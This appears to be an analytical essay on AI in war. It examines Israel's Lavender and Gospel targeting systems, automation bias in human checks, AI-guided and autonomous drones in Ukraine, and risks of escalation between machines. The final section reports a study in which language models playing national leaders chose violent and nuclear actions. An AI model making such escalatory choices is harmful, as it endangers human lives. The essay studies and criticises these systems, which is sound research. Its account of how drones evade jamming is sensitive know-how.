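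### From surveillance data to a score

In earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were among a few dozen senior commanders, and officers built a case against each by hand. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked the junior members. The officers told Abraham that the army used Lavender to find them.

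The software used data from mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, including their phone contacts, locations, photographs and social media. Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), says it also included payments, drone footage and family relationships. Rehak and Human Rights Watch describe the method as "positive-unlabelled learning". The developers start with some people they believe to be militants and a much larger group whose status they don't know. The algorithm looks for features that set the first group apart, then rates everyone from 1 to 100 by how closely they match those features.

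A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of such features for a "target machine" much like Lavender. They include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The Jerusalem Post lists nearly the same features, citing three people who spoke to the Washington Post. Moving house and changing phones are poor evidence in wartime, when civilians flee their homes and lend each other phones.

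The score measures how closely a person resembles the people the developers counted as militants. A score of 80 does not mean an 80 per cent chance that the person is a militant unless someone has checked the scores against known cases. A source who worked with the data team said that the training data included civil defence workers. A program trained on such data will tend to give higher scores to people whose pattern of calls resembles a rescue worker's.

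### From a score to a strike

Officers chose a threshold, and everyone who scored above it became a potential target. The list held 37,000 people at its peak. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

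One senior officer, B., spent about 20 seconds on each name and handled dozens a day. B. confirmed only that the person was a man, for example by voice, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B. described having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the marked men and alerted an officer when one entered his family home. Sometimes the man had left before the strike. Officers compared the number of civilians they expected to kill with a fixed limit. Early in the war, the limit for a junior militant was 15 according to one source and 20 according to another. B. said it later fell to five and rose again. For some senior commanders, the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths. Aircraft usually hit the homes of junior men with unguided bombs, which were cheaper and often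 destroyed the whole building.

The officers' accounts are not entirely consistent. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which is hard to reconcile with the army approving the lists after two weeks. Another said the high limits applied for most of his service. The figures are better evidence of the general scale than of what happened on a given day.

### The Gospel and the supply of buildings

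In November 2023, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* described the Gospel ("Habsora" in Hebrew), a program that combines surveillance data and recommends places to bomb. The article drew on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. The recommended targets include the homes of suspected militants and "power targets", such as high-rises, which the army struck partly to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. Each target file gave the number of civilians likely to die. Under a general order called "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike any target with five or fewer expected civilian deaths.

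Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that the system produced 100 new targets a day in 2021, whereas the army had sometimes produced 50 a year in Gaza. The number of targets that the army actually struck rose much less:

| Operation in Gaza | Days | Targets struck | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266–6,231 | 103–122 |
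| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| From 7 October 2023 | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

The Israeli army already had the Gospel, its target-selection software, in 2021, yet it struck fewer targets per day than in 2012. People who served in 2014 and 2021 said the air force ran out of worthwhile targets in both years. The software removed that limit, but it did not raise the pace by itself. In 2023 commanders wanted to strike far more targets, and there were enough for them to do so.

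### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces reject most of this. In a statement (IDF 2024, last updated on 19 October 2026), they call it "completely false" that the two systems select targets autonomously or that the army uses them unlawfully. The IDF says the Gospel suggests objects that may be worth investigating. An analyst examines each one independently, an intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after weighing the military advantage against the expected civilian harm. The IDF describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" and says an entry in it is never enough to make someone a target.

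In an April 2024 reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes and said that most of its munitions were precision-guided. It told the Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage", according to a report carried by the NZ Herald.

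Much of this describes what the rules require, but armies under pressure do not always follow their own rules, and the officers are describing what people did. Some of the denials also conflict with what Israeli officers have said publicly. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and explained that staff rank the results and set a threshold. Human Rights Watch thinks this was Lavender or a closely related tool. In November 2023, the military's spokesperson said the Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", which goes beyond pointing an analyst to useful files.

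The Israeli military could settle much of the dispute by publishing how often analysts rejected a name or building the software proposed, but it does not appear to have done so. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems, but that the evidence points to speed mattering more than accuracy.

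### What emerged in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off certain cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it had found evidence for elements of that report. This supports what the officers said about the software's inputs, but not what they said about how officers used its scores.

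In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May 2025. Gaza's health authorities had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so roughly five in six of the dead would be civilians. The true share may be lower because the list probably misses some fighters. The Israeli military disputed the figures. Ben Daniel (2026) writes in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that the health ministry's count had passed 72,000 by February 2026, and that Israeli officials had reportedly accepted a total of around 70,000 in January.

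A UN commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, which Israel denies. That finding concerns the whole campaign and does not depend on how Lavender worked. No court appears to have ruled on a strike that began with a Lavender score. The legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rehak argued in a June 2026 paper that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of humanitarian law. In September the film *Naza*, which Abraham made with Rachel Szor, presented further testimony from soldiers. Israeli courts have convicted only two soldiers of harming Palestinians since October 2023, according to *Israel’s military ‘justice’ system is working exactly as intended* (Owen, 2026).

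### What a ten per cent error rate means

If 10 per cent of the 37,000 people on the list did not belong to an armed group, the army marked 3,700 people by mistake. Nobody has published how many of them the army attacked.

The sample behind the estimate was small. If staff checked 300 names and found 30 errors, the true rate could easily be between 7 and 14 per cent, or about 2,600 to 5,200 people. The definition of an error matters more than the sample size. Staff checked whether people in the sample were affiliated with Hamas, and sources said the army sometimes defined a Hamas operative broadly enough to include police officers, so a policeman with no military role could count as a correct result.

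Another reason to doubt the 10 per cent error rate is that it implies 33,300 people on the list were militants. Israel estimated in 2023 that Hamas had about 30,000 members, and Lavender also covered the smaller Islamic Jihad, so the program would have had to find nearly every member of both groups while adding few other people. That would be remarkable for software that started from a partial list. The database reported in 2025 named more than 47,000 active members, which would make the error rate easier to believe if those names were correct.

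The error rate also holds only for the threshold at which staff measured it. B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lowering it adds people who resemble known militants less, so a larger share of them will be civilians. The middle row of this table uses the reported figures, with an assumed threshold of 80, and the other rows are invented:

| Threshold | People marked | Marked by mistake | Error rate | Error rate among those just added |
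|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5% | – |
| 80 | 37,000 | 3,700 | 10% | 16% |
| 70 | 52,000 | 12,700 | 24% | 60% |

Lowering the cutoff from 80 to 70 makes the list 40 per cent longer but more than triples the number of mistakes. An officer who still trusted the original test would believe that nine in ten of the added names were militants, when only four in ten were.

### People as scores

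The Holy See's phrase "reducing victims to data" describes Lavender almost literally, because the system gave each resident a numerical score. Intelligence files, including those officers used to compile by hand, are also data, but a file sets out evidence about one person, whereas a score is based on a pattern found in other people. Human Rights Watch argues that scoring a whole population reverses the legal presumption of civilian status.

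Whether this makes killing easier is harder to establish. The best evidence is a remark by B., who said of the period after 7 October, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." B. meant this partly as praise, and trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Arkin makes a similar argument for robots that feel no anger. The machine's lack of emotion may have prevented some acts of revenge, but it also helped officers approve more strikes on families than any one angry soldier could have carried out.

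### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to say whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. Each person did this ten times, with no recommendation in some rounds.

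Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The advice was random and each question had two answers, so it should have contradicted participants about half the time. If nearly all the changes came after contradictory advice, participants switched in a little under half of those cases.

Holding other factors constant, people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, at 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. People who had failed every practice round switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. Some of this deference is not specific to AI, since a human analyst described as thoroughly trained persuaded people more often than an AI described in the same words.

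Switching answers after seeing advice does not always show automation bias, because someone who drops a wrong answer for a right one has used the advice well. The participants were also members of the public playing a game without casualties. The experiment may understate the problem in Gaza in one respect, because participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, while Lavender's users started from the machine's answer.

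*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, tested a situation closer to that one. Several hundred people, also not a military sample, identified briefly shown targets as enemies or civilians and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell substantially.

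These results support the Holy See's warning, as does the experience of the trained Patriot crews in 2003. But automation bias explains only part of what the officers described. B. recalled checking for mistakes at first and gradually coming to trust the system, but the army had also told officers to treat Lavender's output essentially as an order. An officer who follows an instruction not to check is obeying orders rather than showing automation bias, and training people to be more sceptical of software will not help if their commanders do not allow them time to check.

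### Does a twenty-second check count as control?

A short check can be enough if it can catch the mistakes that the software tends to make. An officer looking at live video of a rocket launcher, for example, may need less than 20 seconds to recognise it. B. said that the most common mistake arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the army bombed the new user at home. Confirming that the user was male could not reveal this. On this account, the check gave officers no useful control, because they could stop a strike but lacked the information to know when they should.

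The army could have checked the names more thoroughly. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At an hour each, 100 analysts would need 37 ten-hour days, and the army's target division employs hundreds of people. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that with enough analysts to examine every recommendation, Lavender could have served as a kind of specialised search engine. If the military's account of its procedures is accurate, analysts used Lavender in roughly this way, and the case gives the Holy See's warning little support.

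A defender of the practice the officers described could say that people exercised control earlier, when they tested the sample, set the threshold and fixed the limits on civilian deaths. Several governments in Geneva would accept advance limits of this kind for autonomous weapons. Balthasar (2026), in *Why ‘human control’ over AI-powered killer robots is harder than it sounds*, likewise argues that oversight must cover a system's whole life, not only the moment of attack. By that standard, the army should have taken a new sample every time it lowered the threshold, but the officers mention only one sample.

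### What the software caused and what commanders caused

Software errors probably account for a small share of the civilian deaths. Suppose that the army bombs 1,000 homes, that 10 per cent of the marked men are civilians, and that five other civilians die in each strike. These figures are illustrative, and the first row of the table is the starting point for the others:

| Case | Strikes | Civilian deaths |
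|---|---|---|
| 10% errors, five bystanders killed per strike | 1,000 | 5,100 |
| No errors, same limit on civilian deaths | 900 | 4,500 |
| 10% errors, stricter limit, one bystander killed per strike | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 50 militants identified by hand, five bystanders killed per strike | 50 | 250 |

Perfect software would prevent 600 of the 5,100 deaths, while a stricter limit would prevent 4,000. The software's larger effect, shown in the last row, was to supply enough names for a permissive rule to be applied a thousand times instead of fifty. The total therefore depends on both the software and the rule.

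Ben Daniel argues that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. That is plausible for the strikes on junior militants at home, but less so for the bombing as a whole. The army struck 2,687 targets in the first five days, before it approved Lavender's lists, and half of them were power targets. Ben Daniel also cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When the chief of staff said the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu answered, "I don't care about targets," and told him to bring down buildings.

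People chose the limits on civilian deaths. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the air campaign against Islamic State, said in 2021 that the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command. Under that rule, Lavender could have produced the same 37,000 names, but the army could have bombed very few of those people at home with their families.

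## Drones in the war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a better test than Gaza of the Holy See's claim that AI-enabled weapons have altered the nature of warfare. Both armies in Ukraine have put software inside their weapons, whereas in Gaza software proposed targets and people carried out the attacks. Drones have certainly changed how the two armies fight, but much of that change came while human pilots were still steering almost every drone, so it is hard to attribute to AI.

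### How a pilot flies a small attack drone

The standard weapon is the first-person-view drone, a four-propeller aircraft 7 to 12 inches across. The pilot wears goggles that show its forward camera feed and flies it into the target, where it explodes. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay 2025) describes six months as a volunteer on a Ukrainian drone team in 2024 and 2025. The team's drones carried up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive, and each sortie cost about $500. The drones had no compass or satellite navigation, so a navigator with access to reconnaissance video talked the pilot towards the target. They also could not hover, so the pilot had little time to aim. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, a typical strike involves three to six people, including the commander who decides whether to attack.

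The pilot's commands reach the drone by radio from up to 10 kilometres away. A jammer breaks this link by transmitting noise on the same frequency. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a jammer close to the drone can overpower a distant pilot. If the pilot is 8 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 200 metres from it, the jammer is forty times closer. In open air its noise then arrives about 1,600 times stronger than the commands, and the drone's receiver can no longer pick them out. A small portable jammer can therefore protect a tank from a pilot far away. Hills and buildings also block the signal as the drone descends, when the pilot most needs control.

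Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent of the sorties Jajcay's team flew. Another 3 per cent failed because Ukrainian forces had switched on their own jammers without warning. At least 3 per cent more failed because of interference from other drones.

### Software for the last stretch

Onboard image recognition removes the need for a radio link at the end of the flight. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes a widely used module called VGI-9. The pilot flies to the area, searches the live video for a target and locks on to it. The drone's computer then finds the same object in each camera frame and steers towards it. Jamming often extends only 200 to 300 metres around the target, so the pilot can lock on from outside the jammed area and the drone can cross it without commands. The drone can hit a vehicle moving at 80 km/h,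 though not reliably at the weakest point of the vehicle's armour.

A second module, ZIR, can also detect targets for the pilot. Its software, trained on publicly available images, recognises infantry, tanks, trucks, minivans and civilian cars from about a kilometre away. The company that makes it wants to build a drone that flies to a given zone, then finds and attacks targets there without contact with a pilot. The two drones could use much the same camera and computer, so an inspector could not tell them apart from outside.

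Armies can also defeat jamming without AI. Some drones unroll a fibre-optic cable behind them, and the pilot sees and steers through it until impact. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that cable drones make up 70 per cent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about 20 per cent. The cable can snag, and in 2025 a drone with 10 kilometres of it cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one of similar range. Still, the popularity of cable drones shows that both armies could have kept up a large drone war with people in control of every attack.

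### How many drones, and how often they hit

The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukraine's drone production at about 5,000 in 2022 and 4.5 million first-person-view drones a year by 2025. It adds that Ukraine could double this output with foreign money, which gives Ukrainian officials a reason to publicise large numbers. The newsletter article *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports that President Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had built 1.5 million drones in the past year. He was arguing that it needed many more.

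Very few of these drones had AI at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million in all, so the share was about 0.5 per cent. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that the Ukrainian military aimed to have AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). Nobody appears to have published a reliable share for 2026. The defence journalist David Axe reports that Ukraine has used AI on a large scale in small drones since 2025 and in longer-range ones since 2026 (*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, 2026).

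The usual figures for hit rates come from CSIS, which found that autonomous navigation raises success from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. CSIS relied on interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in the technology. Jajcay had no such interest and recorded the results of sorties, but only for one team. Without AI guidance, 43 per cent of the team's sorties hit the intended target and exploded, or 20–30 per cent if the total includes missions the team had to decline.

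Jajcay's numbers allow a rough check of the manufacturers' claims. If onboard guidance had saved every sortie lost to enemy jamming, and all of those drones had then hit, the team's hit rate would have risen from 43 to 74 per cent. Guidance could not have saved all of them, because some drones lose contact before the pilot has found anything to lock on to. It might also correct some of the pilots' misses, so the claimed 70 to 80 per cent is possible, but that rate probably comes from missions on which little else went wrong. Guidance could not repair the quarter of drones that had faults before take-off, or the warheads that failed to explode in about a tenth of sorties.

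Even a smaller improvement would let an army make fewer flights or attack more targets. CSIS reports that one or two guided drones can often do the work of eight or nine unguided ones. It also reports that soldiers learn to use the guidance in half an hour to a day, while the basic Ukrainian pilots' course takes about five weeks.

### Did AI change the war, or did the drone?

Estimates of the share of fighting now done by drones range from 60 to 95 per cent, partly because they measure different things. The Institute for the Study of War cites one from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio-warfare expert who now advises President Volodymyr Zelenskyy. The highest, from former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, appears in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026).

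| Figure | What it measures | Who supplies it | Their interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70% | Battlefield casualties caused by drones of all kinds | Advocates of drones; Jajcay calls it "probably broadly accurate" | Advocates want armies to buy drones, while Jajcay advises against it |
| 70% | Injuries to soldiers and civilians from first-person-view drones on roads near Pokrovsk, 2025 | Beskrestnov, citing an unnamed medical facility | Belongs to the Ukrainian war effort |
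| About 80% | Strike missions on both sides | CSIS | Urges the United States to invest in autonomy |
| 95% | Battlefield strikes | Fedorov | Was calling for an "Army of Robots" |

Drones probably cause more than half of the casualties. The casualty figures are more useful here than the lower two rows, which count strikes. Strike counts are weaker evidence of which weapon killed whom, since most of Jajcay's missions were second attacks on targets that a mortar or another drone had already hit. Jajcay's agreement with the casualty figures adds some support because the article is otherwise sceptical.

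Drones have also changed how soldiers live. In ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*, the analyst Rob Lee describes a "kill zone" where soldiers stay underground because a drone may attack anyone who goes outside, and where drones carry the supplies. CSIS quotes a Russian prisoner who saw only drones on the battlefield and no Ukrainian soldiers until surrendering.

The timing suggests that drones, rather than AI, caused most of this. By mid-2025 Jajcay had heard the claim that drones caused 60 to 70 per cent of casualties, but only one Ukrainian drone in 200 had AI enhancement the year before. Large numbers of cheap drones flown by people were enough to make open ground deadly.

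AI has contributed more since then. Axe reports that in spring 2026 longer-range drones with AI targeting began relentlessly hitting Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front, and thinks this may prove decisive. RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* carries the more cautious judgement that Ukraine owes its better results mainly to combining drones with infantry, artillery and other tools. CSIS gives much of the credit to Delta, Ukrainian software that merges drone video, satellite images and civilians' reports into a shared picture of the battlefield. Delta uses some AI to analyse video, but it mainly helps people share information.

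The Holy See's claim is right about drones but premature about AI. It is even weaker if "nature" refers to who decides to kill, because people still choose nearly all the targets. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. This forecast implies that AI was not yet leading them in October 2026.

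### Drones that search for targets themselves

The first widely reported case came from Libya in 2020. In March 2021, the United Nations panel wrote that munitions used there, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any had done so, and the manufacturer said that an operator has to choose the target.

The evidence from Ukraine is better, though nearly all of it comes from one side. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that Russia's V2U loitering munition could use AI to search for and select targets, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The V2U navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia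 has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, because Ukrainian technicians found a suitable computer in captured V2Us but none of the parts an operator would need to control them.

But UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, reports that operators can also fly the V2U by hand over the mobile phone network. The conflicting accounts may describe different versions, since Russia keeps modifying the design. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy but, some pages later, that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

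The best-documented deaths occurred on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed Oleksii Svirin, Roman Karpii and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. The Insider, relaying a New York Times investigation, reports that operators had sent the drone to that station and that its software chose a target in the final stretch of the flight. In the wreckage of such drones, Ukrainian specialists found no antennas for remote control, but they found an Nvidia computer containing pictures of the terrain and code listing the objects the drone should recognise. Engineers had reportedly trained the system to find propane tanks.

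Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes the same drone as guided entirely by AI, which understates the human role, since people chose to attack a petrol station in a city. The drone then failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before it reached a tank, so the immediate cause was poor steering rather than a bad choice of target. The case is borderline under the test that In den Bosch gave the expert group in September. The attackers picked the place themselves, which counts against calling the weapon autonomous. But they left the drone to find a tank, and its software could search for any object of that class, which counts in favour.

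In early December 2026, Russia sent jet-powered drones over Kyiv by day. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that those used on 2 December had an autonomous guidance system, a kind that can run on a computer costing about $100. *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей на базі* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, quotes Beskrestnov as saying that when jamming disrupts such a drone, its standard program keeps searching for a target until the fuel runs out, while another version strikes wherever it is. On 3 December one drone hit the roof of a shopping centre and killed at least four people.

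If Beskrestnov is right, this is the strongest support in the war for the phrase "even more inhumane conduct". Anyone who sends a drone over a city of millions with instructions to hit something before its fuel runs out treats the choice of victim as unimportant. But Beskrestnov works for a government under attack, and nobody has shown that the software chose the shopping centre. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Three days of daylight drones* that, according to UN monitors, civilian deaths in 2026 had already passed the 2025 total. That count does not separate out the effect of autonomy.

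### The attacks on civilians around Kherson

The clearest findings of cruelty with drones concern drones flown by human pilots. In May 2025 the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported that Russian forces had been attacking civilians with small drones since July 2024, in Kherson and along more than 100 kilometres of the Dnipro's right bank. The attacks had killed almost 150 people and injured hundreds. Pilots targeted people walking, cycling or driving, and also struck ambulances. The commission found that the killings were murder as a crime against humanity, and that Russian forces had also committed war crimes.

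In October 2025 the commission extended its findings to an area stretching more than 300 kilometres across three provinces. It concluded that the attacks had driven people from their homes and amounted to a further crime, forcible transfer. Russia denies targeting civilians and has accused Ukraine of similar attacks in occupied areas. The commission could not verify those accusations because it had no access to the areas.

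The live video let the pilots see whom they were attacking, and the commission relied on it in concluding that the pilots had acted deliberately. Russian Telegram channels published some of the footage.

The Kherson attacks count against the Holy See's argument. Leo XIV worries about attackers who do not see the people they kill, but the Kherson pilots watched their victims try to escape and killed them anyway. The pilots could understand what they were doing and could stop at any moment, so the attacks were under human control in the sense that matters most in Geneva. A moratorium on autonomous weapons would not have protected anyone in Kherson, and an autonomous weapon limited to armoured vehicles would not have attacked the cyclists.

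Defenders of the paper can answer that the Holy See asks for human control only as a minimum, and that an army that gives criminal orders will commit crimes with any weapon. This is a fair reply, but defenders who make it concede that Kherson does not support the claim that autonomy makes conduct worse.

Another argument for human control is that it makes responsibility easier to establish. Pilots who chase a cyclist on live video leave evidence of what they saw and intended, and a court can convict them of murder. If the army had instead released a hundred machines programmed to attack anything that moved, prosecutors could still charge the commander who gave the order, but everyone below the commander could claim to have misunderstood the software. The argument is persuasive about investigations after an attack, though few of the Kherson pilots are likely to face trial soon.

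The third and best answer concerns scale. Each attack needed a trained pilot throughout, usually with several people in support, and some of them might have refused. With autonomous drones, a government that wanted to empty a city could release as many as its factories could build, without having to find hundreds of people willing to hunt civilians. This is still a prediction, but the Kyiv attacks make it more plausible, and it supports a ban on weapons that target people even if human pilots are often no kinder than machines.

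### Surrendering to a drone

Suppose a drone finds two soldiers in a shell crater. One drops a rifle and raises both hands. The other lies still with a leg wound and a weapon within reach. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, and on anyone whose wounds have left them unconscious or otherwise unable to fight. Either soldier loses that protection by committing a hostile act or trying to escape.

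The first soldier is therefore protected as soon as the gesture is clear. The second is harder to judge, because a wound alone does not protect a soldier from attack. A soldier with a broken leg can still shoot, and one who is crawling might be trying to escape or only to reach a bandage. A person watching from a reconnaissance drone can wait to see whether the soldier reaches for the rifle. The pilot of a first-person-view drone, which can't hover, has much less time, but can turn away and ask the navigator what the other camera shows.

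Recognition software like ZIR would label both a surrendering soldier and a wounded one as "infantry". Engineers could train it to detect raised hands, and in good light it might do so quite well. But an enemy who learned of the rule could raise both hands whenever a drone approached and pick up the rifle once it had gone. People deal with the same trick by continuing to watch, giving instructions and judging whether the soldier follows them. The wounded soldier is a harder problem for software, because a single image may not show whether someone is unable to fight or lying in ambush. The safest program would never attack people, which is the rule the ICRC and the Holy See want.

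Soldiers have surrendered to unmanned aircraft since 1991, when Iraqi troops on Faylaka Island signalled to an American battleship's reconnaissance drone. In Iraq in 2007, however, according to leaked American military logs, a helicopter crew reported that two men were trying to surrender, and a military lawyer advised that nobody can surrender to an aircraft. The crew then killed the two men. People controlled every step of that attack, and the lawyer's advice was at best doubtful, since the protocol makes no exception for attackers who cannot take prisoners.

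The war in Ukraine has shown that soldiers can surrender to a drone. In late 2022 the Ukrainian government published instructions for Russian soldiers who wanted to do so. In May 2023, near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier named Ruslan Anitin used gestures to plead with the pilots of the drones above his trench. Their commander decided to spare him, and a drone dropped a note telling him to follow it. He walked to the Ukrainian lines under fire from his own side. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade announced that it had captured Russian soldiers using only remotely controlled drones and ground robots.

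Many videos from both sides also show drones killing soldiers who lie wounded or make pleading gestures. Some of those attacks were probably crimes, but a short clip rarely shows whether the person could still fight or what happened just before. Armies choose which videos to release, so nobody can say how often pilots show mercy. Anitin's survival proves only that a pilot can understand a plea that nobody had programmed a machine to recognise.

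Drones that only lock on to a target create a smaller version of the problem. At an assumed 100 km/h, a drone takes about 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre. If a soldier surrenders during that time and the radio link still works, the pilot must turn the drone away. If jamming has cut the link, the pilot cannot see the surrender or redirect the drone, which will hit someone the law already protects. A mortar crew cannot recall a shell either, but a shell has no camera to show the crew that someone is trying to surrender.

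## Experiments on escalation between AI systems in simulated crises

The Holy See warns of "unforeseen interactions between algorithms of opposing factions." The wars in Gaza and Ukraine provide little evidence about this risk, because the reported targeting software in Gaza belonged to only one side, and fighting in Ukraine was already so intense that a battle started by machines would be hard to notice. The danger is greatest where two forces face each other but have not yet fired.

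### How two automated defences could start a battle

Suppose two navies patrol opposite sides of a disputed line at sea, and both have authorised their ships' software to respond without waiting for an officer's approval. The times in this example are invented.

| Time | Event | Rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A navigation fault takes Navy A's drone across the line | None |
| 3 s | Navy B's ship locks its targeting radar on the drone | Track every intruder |
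| 5 s | Navy A's ship jams the radar | A radar lock may mean a shot is coming |
| 9 s | Navy B's ship shoots down the drone | Jamming often precedes an attack |
| 14 s | Navy A's ship fires a missile at the radar | Destroy whatever fires on the fleet |
| 20 s | Navy B's ship fires at the missile and at Navy A's ship | Destroy whatever fires on the fleet |
| 60 s | Officers on both ships finish reading the first alarm | – |

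Each rule is defensible on its own. An officer who saw the radar lock might have radioed the other ship to explain about the drone, but the software's rules didn't call for that. Afterwards, each captain can honestly blame the other, because Navy B fired first, but Navy A was the first to fire at people.

Whether an incident grows depends on both sides' rules. If Navy A answers every act with *a* times the force and Navy B with *b* times, each full round multiplies the force by *a* × *b*. If both numbers are 1.2, the product is 1.44, and after ten rounds the force is about 38 times what it was at the start. If Navy A's number is 1.2 but Navy B's is 0.8, the product is 0.96 and the incident slowly fades. Navy A's engineers know only their own number, so they cannot find out whether an incident will grow or fade by testing their own system.

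Two booksellers' pricing programs drove up each other's prices in a similar way on Amazon in 2011. One kept its price at 0.998 times its rival's, and the other charged 1.27 times the first one's. The asking price of a textbook on fly genetics passed $23 million before anyone stepped in.

*AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) compares automated warfare with the "flash crash" of 2010, a trillion-dollar fall in share prices within about 36 minutes. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped to end the crash, but the paper points out that in war no authority stands above both sides to enforce a safety mechanism. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that politics may also be an obstacle, because leaders who have built a tough policy into their drones may look weak if they soften it.

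But the mechanism needs weapons that can reach the other side, so two missile-defence guns that fire only at incoming missiles could not start this battle. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that faster machines could push a losing country towards nuclear weapons, but also allows that autonomy could sometimes give leaders more time.

### Rivera and colleagues' eight nations

Most of the experimental evidence comes from games in which language models, the technology behind chatbots, play the leaders of rival states. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of five models in 14-turn games. In each game, the same model played all eight fictional nations, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten games for each model in each of three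 opening situations, one of them neutral, for a total of 150 games.

They gave each action a score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. They then added up each nation's points for the turn and averaged them across the eight nations. These are the results from the neutral situation:

| Model | Average score | Violent, non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions |
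|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 2.0% | 0.21% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 2.6% | 0.20% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 5.7% | 7.1% |

The percentages are a better guide to danger than the average score, which adds up actions. Llama-2-Chat has the lowest score in the table although it sometimes used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 scored twice as high without a single violent act because it took roughly three times as many actions, most of them mild.

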